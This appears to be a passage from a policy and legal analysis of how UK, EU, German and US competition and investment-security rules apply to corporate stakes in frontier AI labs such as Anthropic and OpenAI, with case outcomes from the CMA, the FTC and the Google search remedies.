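CMA guidance also covers influence that arises when a company avoids a strategy because it expects a conflict with its investor. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not consider effects on its investors' other businesses when setting its strategy. Officials read many internal documents and found nothing that contradicted this, although managers who drop an idea early may never write it down.

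The analysis of board influence was short because Google had no right to appoint a director. Anthropic confirmed that, as far as it knew, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked for Google.

Dependence was the harder issue. The CMA accepts that a lab can rely so heavily on one company's computing, distribution or money that the company gains material influence without owning many shares. Anthropic had avoided this by spreading its business. Amazon was its main cloud provider in 2023, customers could buy Claude from Amazon or directly from Anthropic, and it had several investors. The CMA said that using more than one supplier doesn't rule out dependence, so it also looked at how Google and Anthropic dealt with each other. They were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical work, and no contract required Google's consent to Anthropic's plans.

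That was enough to end the case. The CMA still checked the size thresholds and found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70m. It did not decide whether the companies met the share of supply test, which requires them to supply together at least a quarter of a particular type of good or service in the UK, but it noted that Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading models. If Google had held a veto over Anthropic's plans, or had supplied nearly all of Anthropic's computing, the CMA might have found material influence. It would then have needed to show that the companies met the share of supply test.

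### Amazon, Mistral and Inflection

The CMA's other decisions turned on different steps of the test.

| Deal | Decision | What decided it | What could have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | A contract that made Mistral depend on Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of harm | A stronger competitor in Britain |
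| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small on turnover and share of supply | More UK sales |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | A veto, or heavy dependence on Google |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later step up to de facto control | More control over OpenAI's computing or plans |

Microsoft put only €15m into Mistral, which would convert into less than 1% of the company. The CMA looked into the partnership anyway because Microsoft also supplied computing and sold Mistral's models. It concluded that Mistral did not depend on Microsoft for computing or distribution. In the Google decision, the CMA cited this case to support its view that a computing or distribution contract can give a partner material influence over a lab if it makes the lab dependent enough.

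Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that a team with its know-how can count as a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few British users for its loss to make much difference to competition.

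The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the two companies together supplied less than 25% of any relevant service. This makes the Amazon decision the least useful precedent of the five. It reflects the small size of Anthropic's British business in 2024, which has grown enormously since.

### Fifteen months on Microsoft and OpenAI

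The Microsoft inquiry produced much more evidence about influence. The CMA opened it in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, because Microsoft's part in those events suggested it might have gained control of OpenAI's policy.

Microsoft conceded that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). OpenAI at first denied this, but in September 2024 it changed its position and described levers that Microsoft might use over five essential inputs, which the CMA has redacted. OpenAI was seeking looser terms from Microsoft around that time, so it may have had a reason to stress its dependence. The change is a reason not to rely on what a lab says about its investors.

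The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. It also found that Microsoft's hold over computing had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies on other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a project with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The project did not go ahead, but the published text doesn't show why.

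Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI struck a deal with Apple, chose which models to build and found new investors. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return, although he might not have come back without Microsoft's support. It also found that Microsoft did not have a decisive say in choosing the new directors.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. The CMA relied particularly on changes made in January 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI obtain more computing elsewhere. The result could have been different if OpenAI had still bought all its computing from Microsoft. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes that the inquiry took 15 months and that important terms changed during it. Companies can therefore improve their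 chances of avoiding a merger finding by loosening a contract before the CMA decides.

Microsoft's original influence escaped review because of timing. In 2019 OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, so the CMA saw no reason to investigate, and the partnership would probably have fallen below the size thresholds anyway. When Microsoft sent a briefing note in February 2023, officials decided that its influence dated from 2019 and had not changed, and by then the four-month period for review had long passed. *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, in National Technology News, reports criticism of the outcome from digital rights campaigners, including Rosa Curling of Foxglove.

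### The EU and German tests

The European Commission reviews a deal only if the buyer gains decisive influence, which roughly means the power to determine a company's strategy or to veto its most important decisions. A right to block the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers can be enough, but a right to give advice is not. The companies must also meet a turnover threshold. Under the main one, they need combined worldwide turnover above €5bn, and at least two of them need more than €250m each in the EU.

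The European Commission concluded in mid-2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI through their partnership. Seven national authorities then asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves.

Germany's test lies between the British and EU ones. It automatically covers an investor that reaches 25% of a company's capital or votes, so non-voting shares count towards the threshold. Below 25%, the Federal Cartel Office can act if the stake brings "competitively significant influence", which usually means a position similar to that of a shareholder with 25% of the votes. In 2008 the office barred the Austrian group A-TEC from holding 13.75% of a copper producer, because attendance at shareholder meetings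 was so low that A-TEC could have blocked major resolutions.

In Germany, the influence generally has to come from ownership or rights attached to it. A supply contract can strengthen an investor's position but is unlikely to be enough on its own. British officials can give contracts more weight.

The German office examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in November 2023, just before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and reached nearly the same result as British officials for much the same reason. It thought Microsoft had probably gained competitively significant influence in 2019, but OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany then, and Microsoft's later investments had not created a new merger. The office said it might look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

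A year later, the German office agreed with the CMA that the Inflection deal was a merger, but it couldn't review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

### A telecom's 0.3% and a supplier's 14%

SK Telecom owns about 0.3% of Anthropic. Amazon has a non-voting stake of about 14.5% and a computing contract with Anthropic worth at least $110bn to Amazon. No authority has ruled on either stake as it stands now, so the results below are estimates.

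| Test | SK Telecom | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| UK: material influence | Almost certainly not | Possible, depending mostly on how far Anthropic relies on Amazon |
| Germany: competitively significant influence | No | Unlikely without stronger ownership rights |
| EU: decisive influence | No | Very unlikely |

SK Telecom has no known board seat or veto, and Anthropic doesn't depend on it for money or sales. The planned Korean data centre could eventually supply computing power, but its one gigawatt would be small compared with the ten gigawatts that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to obtain from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. The Mistral decision suggests that British officials might still ask about the data-centre contract, but they would be unlikely to find that it gave SK Telecom much influence.

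Amazon is a closer case in Britain. Its stake is just under the 15% at which the CMA usually starts to examine a shareholding, although that threshold was written for voting shares. The computing contract runs until 2036, and Amazon's marketplace sells Claude to many business customers. However, Amazon's $110bn is only about 12% of Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure commitments, and Anthropic has enough cash to survive easily without Amazon's next payment.

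On the public evidence, the CMA would probably find that Amazon has no material influence over Anthropic. Internal documents could change that, for example if they showed Anthropic dropping a product because Amazon objected. Google supplies more of Anthropic's computing power than Amazon does, so the same evidence would more strongly suggest material influence in a case about Google.

Under German law, the size of Amazon's stake could matter more than the contract. A stake of 25% of capital automatically counts as a merger, and Amazon would hold 23.6% of Anthropic if it alone converted all its notes. For now, the 12% cap on conversion keeps its stake much lower. Amazon also cannot gain influence as A-TEC did, through low attendance at shareholder meetings, because its shares have no votes.

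Under the EU's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract, combined with a shareholding, can occasionally give a supplier decisive influence. Amazon would need to be able to use its contract and shareholding to determine or block Anthropic's main decisions. That is hard to imagine while the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes and Google and Microsoft also supply computing.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

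The thresholds introduced in January 2025 make it much easier for a partnership with Anthropic to qualify. If only 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from the UK, that would be $170m, or more than £100m, in three months. Google would probably also meet the hybrid threshold, since it handles more than 90% of British internet searches. The threshold test, which ended the Amazon inquiry in 2024, would therefore be unlikely to end a new one, and the case would depend on material influence.

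The British government has proposed to define material influence more tightly. The CMA had already clarified its guidance in October 2025, without any change in the law. In January 2026 the government consulted on replacing the CMA's open-ended discretion with a fixed list of factors. Conventus Law's *UK government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* gives five:

- shares or voting rights, alone or combined with other factors
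- rights to sit on the board or appoint directors
- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

Nearly everything the CMA considered in the Google case would fit on this list. An investor's general standing in the industry is not listed separately, but officials could probably still consider it alongside a shareholding. The CMA supported the list in its response to the proposals, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, and asked for no additions. In *Pushing ahead*, Norton Rose Fulbright also expects little practical difference.

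The government included a Competition Reform Bill in its plans for Parliament on 13 May 2026. Keir Starmer's government, which proposed the changes, has since left office. At the end of October the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing responses to its consultation, so investors could not yet rely on the new list.

The European Commission has published draft merger guidelines that give more weight to efficiencies, such as lower costs or better products. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies* see a deliberate turn towards innovation and investment. A cloud company could use this change to argue that its chips help a lab build better models. But such guidelines apply once the Commission has the power to review a deal, and they don't give it the power to review a minority stake.

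### Whether anyone has reviewed the deals of 2026

There is no public sign that the CMA, the Commission or the German office has formally reviewed the stakes and contracts that Amazon and Google agreed with Anthropic in 2026. The CMA's 2024 decision on Google covered the partnership "in its current form". Google has since paid Anthropic far more money and obtained at least $121.3bn in orders.

Officials may have looked at the new deals informally. Companies can send the CMA a briefing note, as Microsoft did in 2023, and the public may not hear about it if the CMA takes no action. Microsoft's note is publicly known only because a later inquiry mentioned it.

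The CMA may still have time to act, because Google bought its latest shares on 19 November 2026 and the four-month period for that purchase would end around 19 March 2027. British law also lets officials treat purchases made within two years as one transaction, which could bring in the April deals. The CMA would still have to show that the purchases gave Google material influence it did not already have. Google's lack of votes and Anthropic's large cash reserves make that difficult, even though the contracts are much bigger than in 2024.

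### Should authorities have wider powers?

The best argument for wider powers is the gap in the rules that left Microsoft's influence over OpenAI outside merger control. A young lab may have no sales in Britain or Germany when a large company gains influence over it. By the time the lab is important, the review period has ended, and the investor can keep its influence without review unless it moves to a higher level of control. Merger law developed around companies that usually grow more slowly than OpenAI, which went from selling nothing in the UK to having the most popular chatbot in the world in under four years.

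A stake can also weaken competition without giving any influence. Suppose Google could take a contract away from Anthropic, which would add $100m to Google's profit and cut Anthropic's value by $100m. Google owns 13.3% of Anthropic, so it would lose $13.3m through its shares and gain only $86.7m overall. It would still want the contract, but slightly less. With a 0.3% stake, the loss would be $0.3m. Tests based on control miss this effect because it doesn't depend on votes, advice or contracts between the two companies.

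In 2014 the Commission considered extending merger review to such stakes. Its proposal covered stakes of around 20% or more in an investor's competitors, suppliers or customers, and stakes between 5% and 20% if the investor also had something like a board seat or access to sensitive information. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic might well have qualified, while SK Telecom's would not have. The Commission dropped the idea after companies objected to the extra paperwork, and because few minority stakes seemed to cause harm.

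Opponents of broad powers object to the uncertainty they create. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, argues that the CMA has stretched its tests to cover deals with little connection to the UK, and that this has reduced business confidence. It wants limits beyond the proposed list. UK Private Capital, which represents investment firms, suggested that Britain consider the EU's standard of decisive influence instead. That standard would have prevented the CMA from examining most of the AI partnerships, including the early stages of Microsoft's.

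These groups represent companies that would benefit from fewer reviews, but delay could still harm a lab. In 2023 Anthropic needed money and computing power that few companies could provide. An investor might have offered less, or gone elsewhere, if it had expected a 15-month inquiry. Small labs have the most to lose because they have fewer investors to choose from and less cash to keep them running during a review.

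There is little sign that the British inquiries deterred investment in the largest labs. OpenAI raised $6.6bn in October 2024, ten months into the CMA's investigation, and Microsoft took part. This is weak evidence of how wider powers would affect investment, because investors may have guessed correctly that the CMA would not intervene. In *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime*, written for the consumer group Which?, McDonald similarly finds that several of the government's proposed reforms lack supporting evidence.

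The risk of deterring investors also depends on whether a deal needs approval before it can be completed. In Britain, companies don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, and an investor can usually pay the lab before any review begins. In Germany and at EU level, companies must notify qualifying deals and wait for approval before completing them. Extending those rules to minority stakes could delay a lab's funding by weeks or months, even when the stake is harmless.

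A longer review period for labs with few sales would address the timing problem without making every small stake reviewable. Britain could, for example, let the CMA return to a partnership once the lab's UK turnover passed £100m. The investor would face the risk of a late review for years, and might ask for a lower share price. But in the meantime the investor would have its shares and the lab would have its money, and having the money early matters most to a young company that needs to buy computing power.

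## How United States antitrust law treats these stakes

American law, unlike British and EU law, lets officials review a minority stake without requiring that it give the investor a certain level of influence over the company. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a competition law from 1914, bars a company from acquiring "the whole or any part of the stock" of another if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024), the section's text in the U.S. Code, also covers "other share capital" and assets, so an investor can't avoid the law just by buying non-voting shares.

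The US government could therefore challenge Google's 13.3% stake in Anthropic even if Google had no say in how Anthropic was run. It might argue that Google has less reason to compete with Claude because Google would share in Anthropic's losses. But the government would have to convince a court that the stake was likely to reduce competition substantially, which is much harder than showing that the incentive exists. If Google competed less hard for a customer, OpenAI might win that customer instead.

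Section 7 of the Clayton Act exempts investors who buy stock solely for investment and don't use it to reduce competition. The FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce the Act, think an investor must meet these conditions for as long as it owns the shares. An investor can lose the exemption by pressing for particular operational or strategic decisions, according to *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*.

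The best-known case about a supplier's minority stake involved the chemical company du Pont, which bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and later supplied about two-thirds of the carmaker's paint finishes. The government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the stake broke section 7 because it gave du Pont an unfair advantage in winning GM's orders. Du Pont eventually had to give up the shares. They carried votes, unlike Amazon's shares in Anthropic, so the comparison is loose. But the case shows that American officials can challenge a stake 30 years after the purchase, whereas Britain's CMA normally has four months.

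### When an investor must notify the government

Section 7 applies to deals of any size, but companies have to report only large ones in advance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, both sides notify the government and then wait 30 days before completing the deal, as Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026) explains.

Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the current thresholds. A deal can require notification if the buyer would end up holding more than $133.9m of the other company's voting securities or assets. For holdings of up to $535.5m, the companies must also meet a size test, generally sales or assets of at least $267.8m for one and $26.8m for the other. The size test doesn't apply above $535.5m.

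Voting securities let their holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares gain a vote only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so Amazon and Google can never vote them and probably don't have to report buying them. Even if officials treated Class N as convertible, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* would exempt the purchases regardless of their value. Someone who bought a large block from Amazon would receive voting shares and might have to report the purchase.

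FTC staff count a convertible note as a voting security if it can turn into voting shares, but the same exemption applies when the investor buys it. The duty to notify can arise later, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conversion and acquisition* treats each conversion as a new acquisition.

Suppose a partner lends a lab $100m through notes that convert into 20 million voting shares, at $5 each. If the shares trade at $83 when it converts the notes, it will receive stock worth $1.66bn. It must normally notify the government and wait before converting, even though it lent only $100m. Amazon's conversion in November 2026 gave it non-voting stock, so this rule probably didn't apply.

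Investors have bought very large stakes under the exemption. In a 1999 letter to FTC staff, lawyers described a buyer that had paid $22.9m for about 32% of a private company. The buyer had not filed because it received non-voting convertible stock.

In a reply letter, FTC staff (2006) considered a purchase of non-voting convertible securities exempt from notification even though the investor would also get a contractual right to choose 40% of the board. British officials would almost certainly have found material influence. Staff letters don't bind the FTC's commissioners, but this one shows how far the American duty to notify depends on votes rather than influence.

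The agencies also receive less information in each filing than they wanted. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a form that required significantly more information and documents. A Texas court struck it down a year later, finding that the FTC hadn't shown that the benefits justified the extra cost. The old form returned in March 2026, although companies could still choose the new one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* (2026).

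### Why a commercial partner may not be a passive investor

An investor can buy a company's voting shares without notifying the government if it buys solely for investment and ends up with no more than 10% of them. In an example from the FTC (1996), an investor that holds 6% and buys another 7% can't use this exemption for the second purchase, whatever its intentions, because it would then hold 13%.

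An investor with a stake below 10% must have "no intention of participating" in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC (2015) lists conduct that suggests such an intention, such as nominating a director, sitting on the board, asking other shareholders for their votes, or competing with the company.

The FTC applied this test to three funds run by Third Point, an investment firm, which bought shares in Yahoo in 2011. Each fund held less than 10% of Yahoo, but its stake was worth more than $66m, the filing threshold at the time. While the funds were buying, Third Point was looking for a new chief executive for the company and drawing up its own list of candidates for the board. The FTC could have sought penalties of up to $16,000 a day, but accepted an order restricting the funds' use of the exemption.

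A commercial agreement doesn't by itself disqualify an investor from the exemption for passive investors. Staff at the FTC (1996) considered a company that planned to buy 9.9% of a smaller one while agreeing to connect their products and market them together. They allowed the exemption because the products did different steps of the same job, so customers wouldn't choose between them. If the two companies had been competitors, staff would have presumed that the investor wasn't passive unless it showed otherwise.

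This presumption would be a problem for Microsoft, which sells rival models, if it held voting shares in Anthropic. Google would face the same problem if it bought voting shares, and its right to advise Anthropic's managers would make it even harder to claim that it was passive. The non-voting shares Google already owns wouldn't count towards the 10% limit.

Nvidia doesn't compete with Anthropic in the same way, but it is a very large supplier. In a 1999 letter, FTC staff accepted that an investor with less than 1% of a company might also supply it. Those supplies would have been insignificant to both businesses, so the letter is little help to an investor whose chips are essential to a lab.

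| What the investor buys | Must it notify first? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | No | They don't let it elect directors |
| Notes that convert into voting shares | No | The duty can arise when it converts them |
| Up to 10% of voting shares, as a passive investor | No | The investment exemption applies |
| Up to 10% of voting shares in a competitor | Probably, if the holding is large enough | The FTC presumes that it isn't passive |
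| More than 10% of voting shares | Yes, if the holding is large enough | The investment exemption stops at 10% |

SK Telecom's purchase in the first half of 2026 is a harder case. It paid only $92m, but the rules count an investor's whole holding, which was worth about $2.3bn at that price. If its shares carried voting rights, which is unclear, SK Telecom would have needed an exemption to avoid filing.

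SK Telecom's stake of about 0.3% is far below 10%, and its work on a custom Claude resembles the collaboration that FTC staff accepted in 1996. But officials might see its A.X model as a competitor to Claude. SK Telecom could argue that the two don't compete in the United States. FTC staff accepted a similar argument from another investor (FTC, 2012), but withdrew that advice in 2016. Notifications are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether SK Telecom filed one.

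### Shared directors and observer seats

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, even if neither owns a stake in the other. In 2026 it applies if each company has more than $54.4m of capital, surplus and undivided profits (Davis Polk, *2026 HSR Act jurisdictional thresholds, filing fees and interlocking director thresholds announced*, 2026). It makes an exception if either company's competing sales are below about $5.4m (Mondaq, 2026).

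Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The overlap mattered little at first, because OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020. By the time he left, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions and Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing, which made the overlap harder to defend. Hoffman said he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and his departure isn't evidence that anyone enforced section 8 of the Clayton Act.

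Section 8 doesn't obviously apply to the observer seat that Microsoft held at OpenAI after Sam Altman's return, because an observer is neither a director nor an officer. But an observer can hear a rival's plans just as a director can, and could report them to the investor.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. It said that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Microsoft may also have wanted to avoid regulators' attention, though it didn't give that as a reason.

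FTC staff's advice on notification has become stricter about board observers. In 2012, staff replied that an investor could claim the investment exemption even if its observer received everything sent to the board (FTC, 2012). In November 2018, staff added that the exemption might not be available, depending on how involved the observer was. An investor with voting shares may therefore have to choose between an observer seat and an exemption from filing.

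### The proposal that Google sell its Anthropic stake

The most direct US antitrust threat to a corporate stake in a frontier lab came from a case about web search. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. In November, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies that included making Google sell its Chrome browser and its interests in companies with competing AI products. According to Mintz (2025), the department was concerned that these investments could help Google entrench its search monopoly.

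Anthropic was not a party to the case, but in February 2025 it told the court that the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). Anthropic argued that a forced, rapid sale could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money, as MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* reports. Buyers offer less when they know the seller has a deadline, and a low price for Google's stake could have weakened Anthropic's position in its next funding round.

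The Justice Department was willing to let Anthropic file a written argument but opposed a sworn statement from co-founder Tom Brown, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*.

On 7 March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cited evidence that banning such investments could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of Google's investments in, and collaborations with, current or potential search rivals.

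That change would have filled much of the gap in the ordinary notification rules, at least for Google. Those rules generally don't cover non-voting shares or commercial partnerships, which are Google's main ties to Anthropic. Under the change, Google would have had to report both if Anthropic counted as a potential search rival.

Anthropic objected to this version too. *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* (Godoy, 2025) reports that the company called advance notice a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, and argued that without Google's investments only the largest technology companies would be left at the frontier.

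Anthropic's case against a forced sale was stronger than its case against advance notice. In early 2025 it still needed investors' money to pay for computing, so a sale of Google's shares at a low price could have harmed it. Advance notice would mostly have meant paperwork and some delay, which might deter Google from a small investment but probably not from one worth billions of dollars.

Mehta rejected the reporting requirement in September 2025, writing that it bore "no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct" (opinion reproduced in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*). That conduct had concerned contracts for distributing Google's search engine.

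The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025 and lasts six years, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The main remedies, according to the Justice Department, bar Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and require it to share some search data with rivals and offer them search results and advertisements. Google can keep its stake in Anthropic and buy more without giving the special notice that the department wanted.

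The ban on exclusive Gemini contracts may matter more to Anthropic than the dispute over the shares did. Phone makers that install Gemini can still offer Claude, and Google can't pay them not to.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked the court in October 2026 to overturn the monopoly ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. The appeals are unlikely to force Google to sell its AI stakes, because the government dropped that demand before the remedies trial.

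### Ferguson, Holyoak and the FTC staff study

The FTC's January 2025 staff study examined the labs' partnerships directly. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish it but dissented from the part about possible harm to competition. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that staff had finished within a year and covered only three partnerships. He advised readers to skip the part he disputed or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

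Ferguson's criticism is fair if someone uses the study as proof that the partnerships reduce competition, since staff had not measured their effects. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the discussion out, because staff had labelled the issues it covered as areas to watch. Ferguson shared some of their concerns. He wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition, but he feared that hasty regulation could drive the industry abroad.

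Holyoak thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI products. In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she suggested next examining whether contracts between cloud companies and labs contained terms that restricted free speech. Such terms could overlap with safety policy. If a cloud company required a lab to block certain answers, officials might disagree about whether that was a sensible safeguard or censorship.

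Ferguson became the FTC's chair days later. *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025) predicted that the agency would examine large technology companies' role in AI more closely. Outsiders can't easily check that prediction because the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential.

In September 2026 the FTC announced an inquiry into potential consumer harms from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The FTC could find that a chatbot harms its users without deciding anything about the lab's investors, and a partnership could reduce competition even if the lab's products were safe.

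### Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face

The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid merger review. Groq designs chips for running AI models. In the $20bn deal, announced in December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, but didn't buy the company. Investigators could seek fines but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

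The case may be hard to prove because Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. But section 7 covers buying part of a company's assets, so the department could argue that the licence and the hiring together amounted to an acquisition. Britain's CMA reasoned similarly about Microsoft's deal with Inflection. If American courts agreed, a strategic investor could face merger review for hiring a lab's staff and licensing its technology, even if it bought no more shares.

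Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.9bn is an ordinary takeover. Officials want to know whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The article also describes a wider, years-old investigation into Nvidia's stakes in other companies and whether it has pressured chip buyers.

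The wider investigation is more relevant to the labs. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could give faster deliveries to customers that avoid AMD's chips, and a customer might comply whether or not Nvidia owned a stake in it. A stake could add to the pressure if the customer hoped for another investment from Nvidia. To show that the stakes mattered, officials could compare Nvidia's prices and delivery times for companies it partly owns with those for similar customers in which it has no stake.

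## National security rules and the government as customer

Competition officials consider how a stake affects rivals and customers. National security officials have three other aims that affect AI labs: keeping sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, keeping suppliers available to their own agencies, and building an AI industry at home. These aims can conflict. The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Fortune reported, also caused Americans to lose access to both models.

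### When the US reviews a small foreign stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can approve a deal, attach conditions, or ask the president to block or undo it. Before a 2018 law, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. It can now also review much smaller investments in companies that develop critical technology, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data.

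These smaller investments have no minimum size for review, so even a 0.3% stake can be reviewed if it gives the investor any one of three rights.

| Right | What counts | Does SK Telecom have it at Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| A board or observer seat | Also the right to nominate someone | Not as far as is known |
| Access to non-public technical information | Know-how needed to design, develop, test or make critical technology, but not financial results | Possibly, depending on the 2023 partnership agreement |
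| A say in decisions about critical technology | Vetoes, and also a right to be consulted or give advice, but not ordinary shareholder votes | Not as far as is known |

The last right is a much lower threshold than Britain's test of material influence. Google's right to advise Anthropic's managers did not amount to material influence in Britain, but a similar right could bring a foreign investor's stake within CFIUS review. Google is American, so CFIUS has no role in its investment.

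SK Telecom's joint project with Anthropic matters more for CFIUS review than the size of its stake. Under the 2023 agreement, SK Telecom's experts commented on Claude's answers and Anthropic did the training. SK Telecom probably learned nothing that would bring its investment under review if it only received a finished model to use. But even a tiny stake could be reviewed if its engineers also saw Anthropic's training methods or received the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). CFIUS generally can't review a supply contract without an investment, but SK Telecom bought its shares and signed the partnership at the same time, so officials could treat them as one deal.

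CFIUS would also need to show that Anthropic had critical technology, which mostly means technology under US export controls. In 2023 those controls did not specifically cover AI model weights. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to control the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. SK Telecom therefore had a good argument that its first investments fell outside the rules. The argument would be weaker for a purchase made while the government required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's best models, as it did in June 2026.

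An investor that gains one of the three rights must usually notify CFIUS at least 30 days before completing the deal if exporting the technology to its country would require a licence. The penalty for failing to notify can reach $5m or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Some investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from review of small stakes, but South Korean investors are not.

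No public record shows a CFIUS review of SK Telecom's stake. One may have taken place, since CFIUS keeps filings confidential, and it can still examine a completed deal years later. But the known facts suggest a low risk, because the stake is very small and has no board seat, and most of the specialist knowledge in the companies' project went to Anthropic.

The White House ended SK Telecom's access to Mythos in June without needing CFIUS, and SK Telecom kept its shares. If officials mainly want to stop a foreign company from using a model, cutting off its access is much faster than reviewing its investment.

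### Money from Singapore and Abu Dhabi

Foreign governments have also invested in frontier labs through state funds. Singapore's GIC was one of the two lead investors in Anthropic's $30bn funding round in February 2026. The round also included Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that has backed OpenAI too.

CFIUS applies the same three tests to these funds, plus an extra filing rule. A foreign investor must notify CFIUS if a single foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25% of the votes in a company with critical technology. GIC, Temasek and MGX own far less than 25% of Anthropic, and none is known to have a board seat. CFIUS has not publicly objected to their stakes, and may have seen the funds as ordinary financial investors.

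An investor like MGX may have more influence than its formal rights give it. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre. A lab that hopes for more money, land or electricity from the UAE government has a reason to keep it happy, even if that government has no right to advise the lab.

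Amodei acknowledged a similar problem in a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff. He expected that taking Gulf money would enrich authoritarian rulers, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it. By the time Anthropic listed, it had enough cash to turn down Gulf investors, so their bargaining power had probably shrunk.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-controlled customers

CFIUS looks at who invests in an American company, and Anthropic has its own rule about who owns its customers. It had long refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could get around this by buying through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates.

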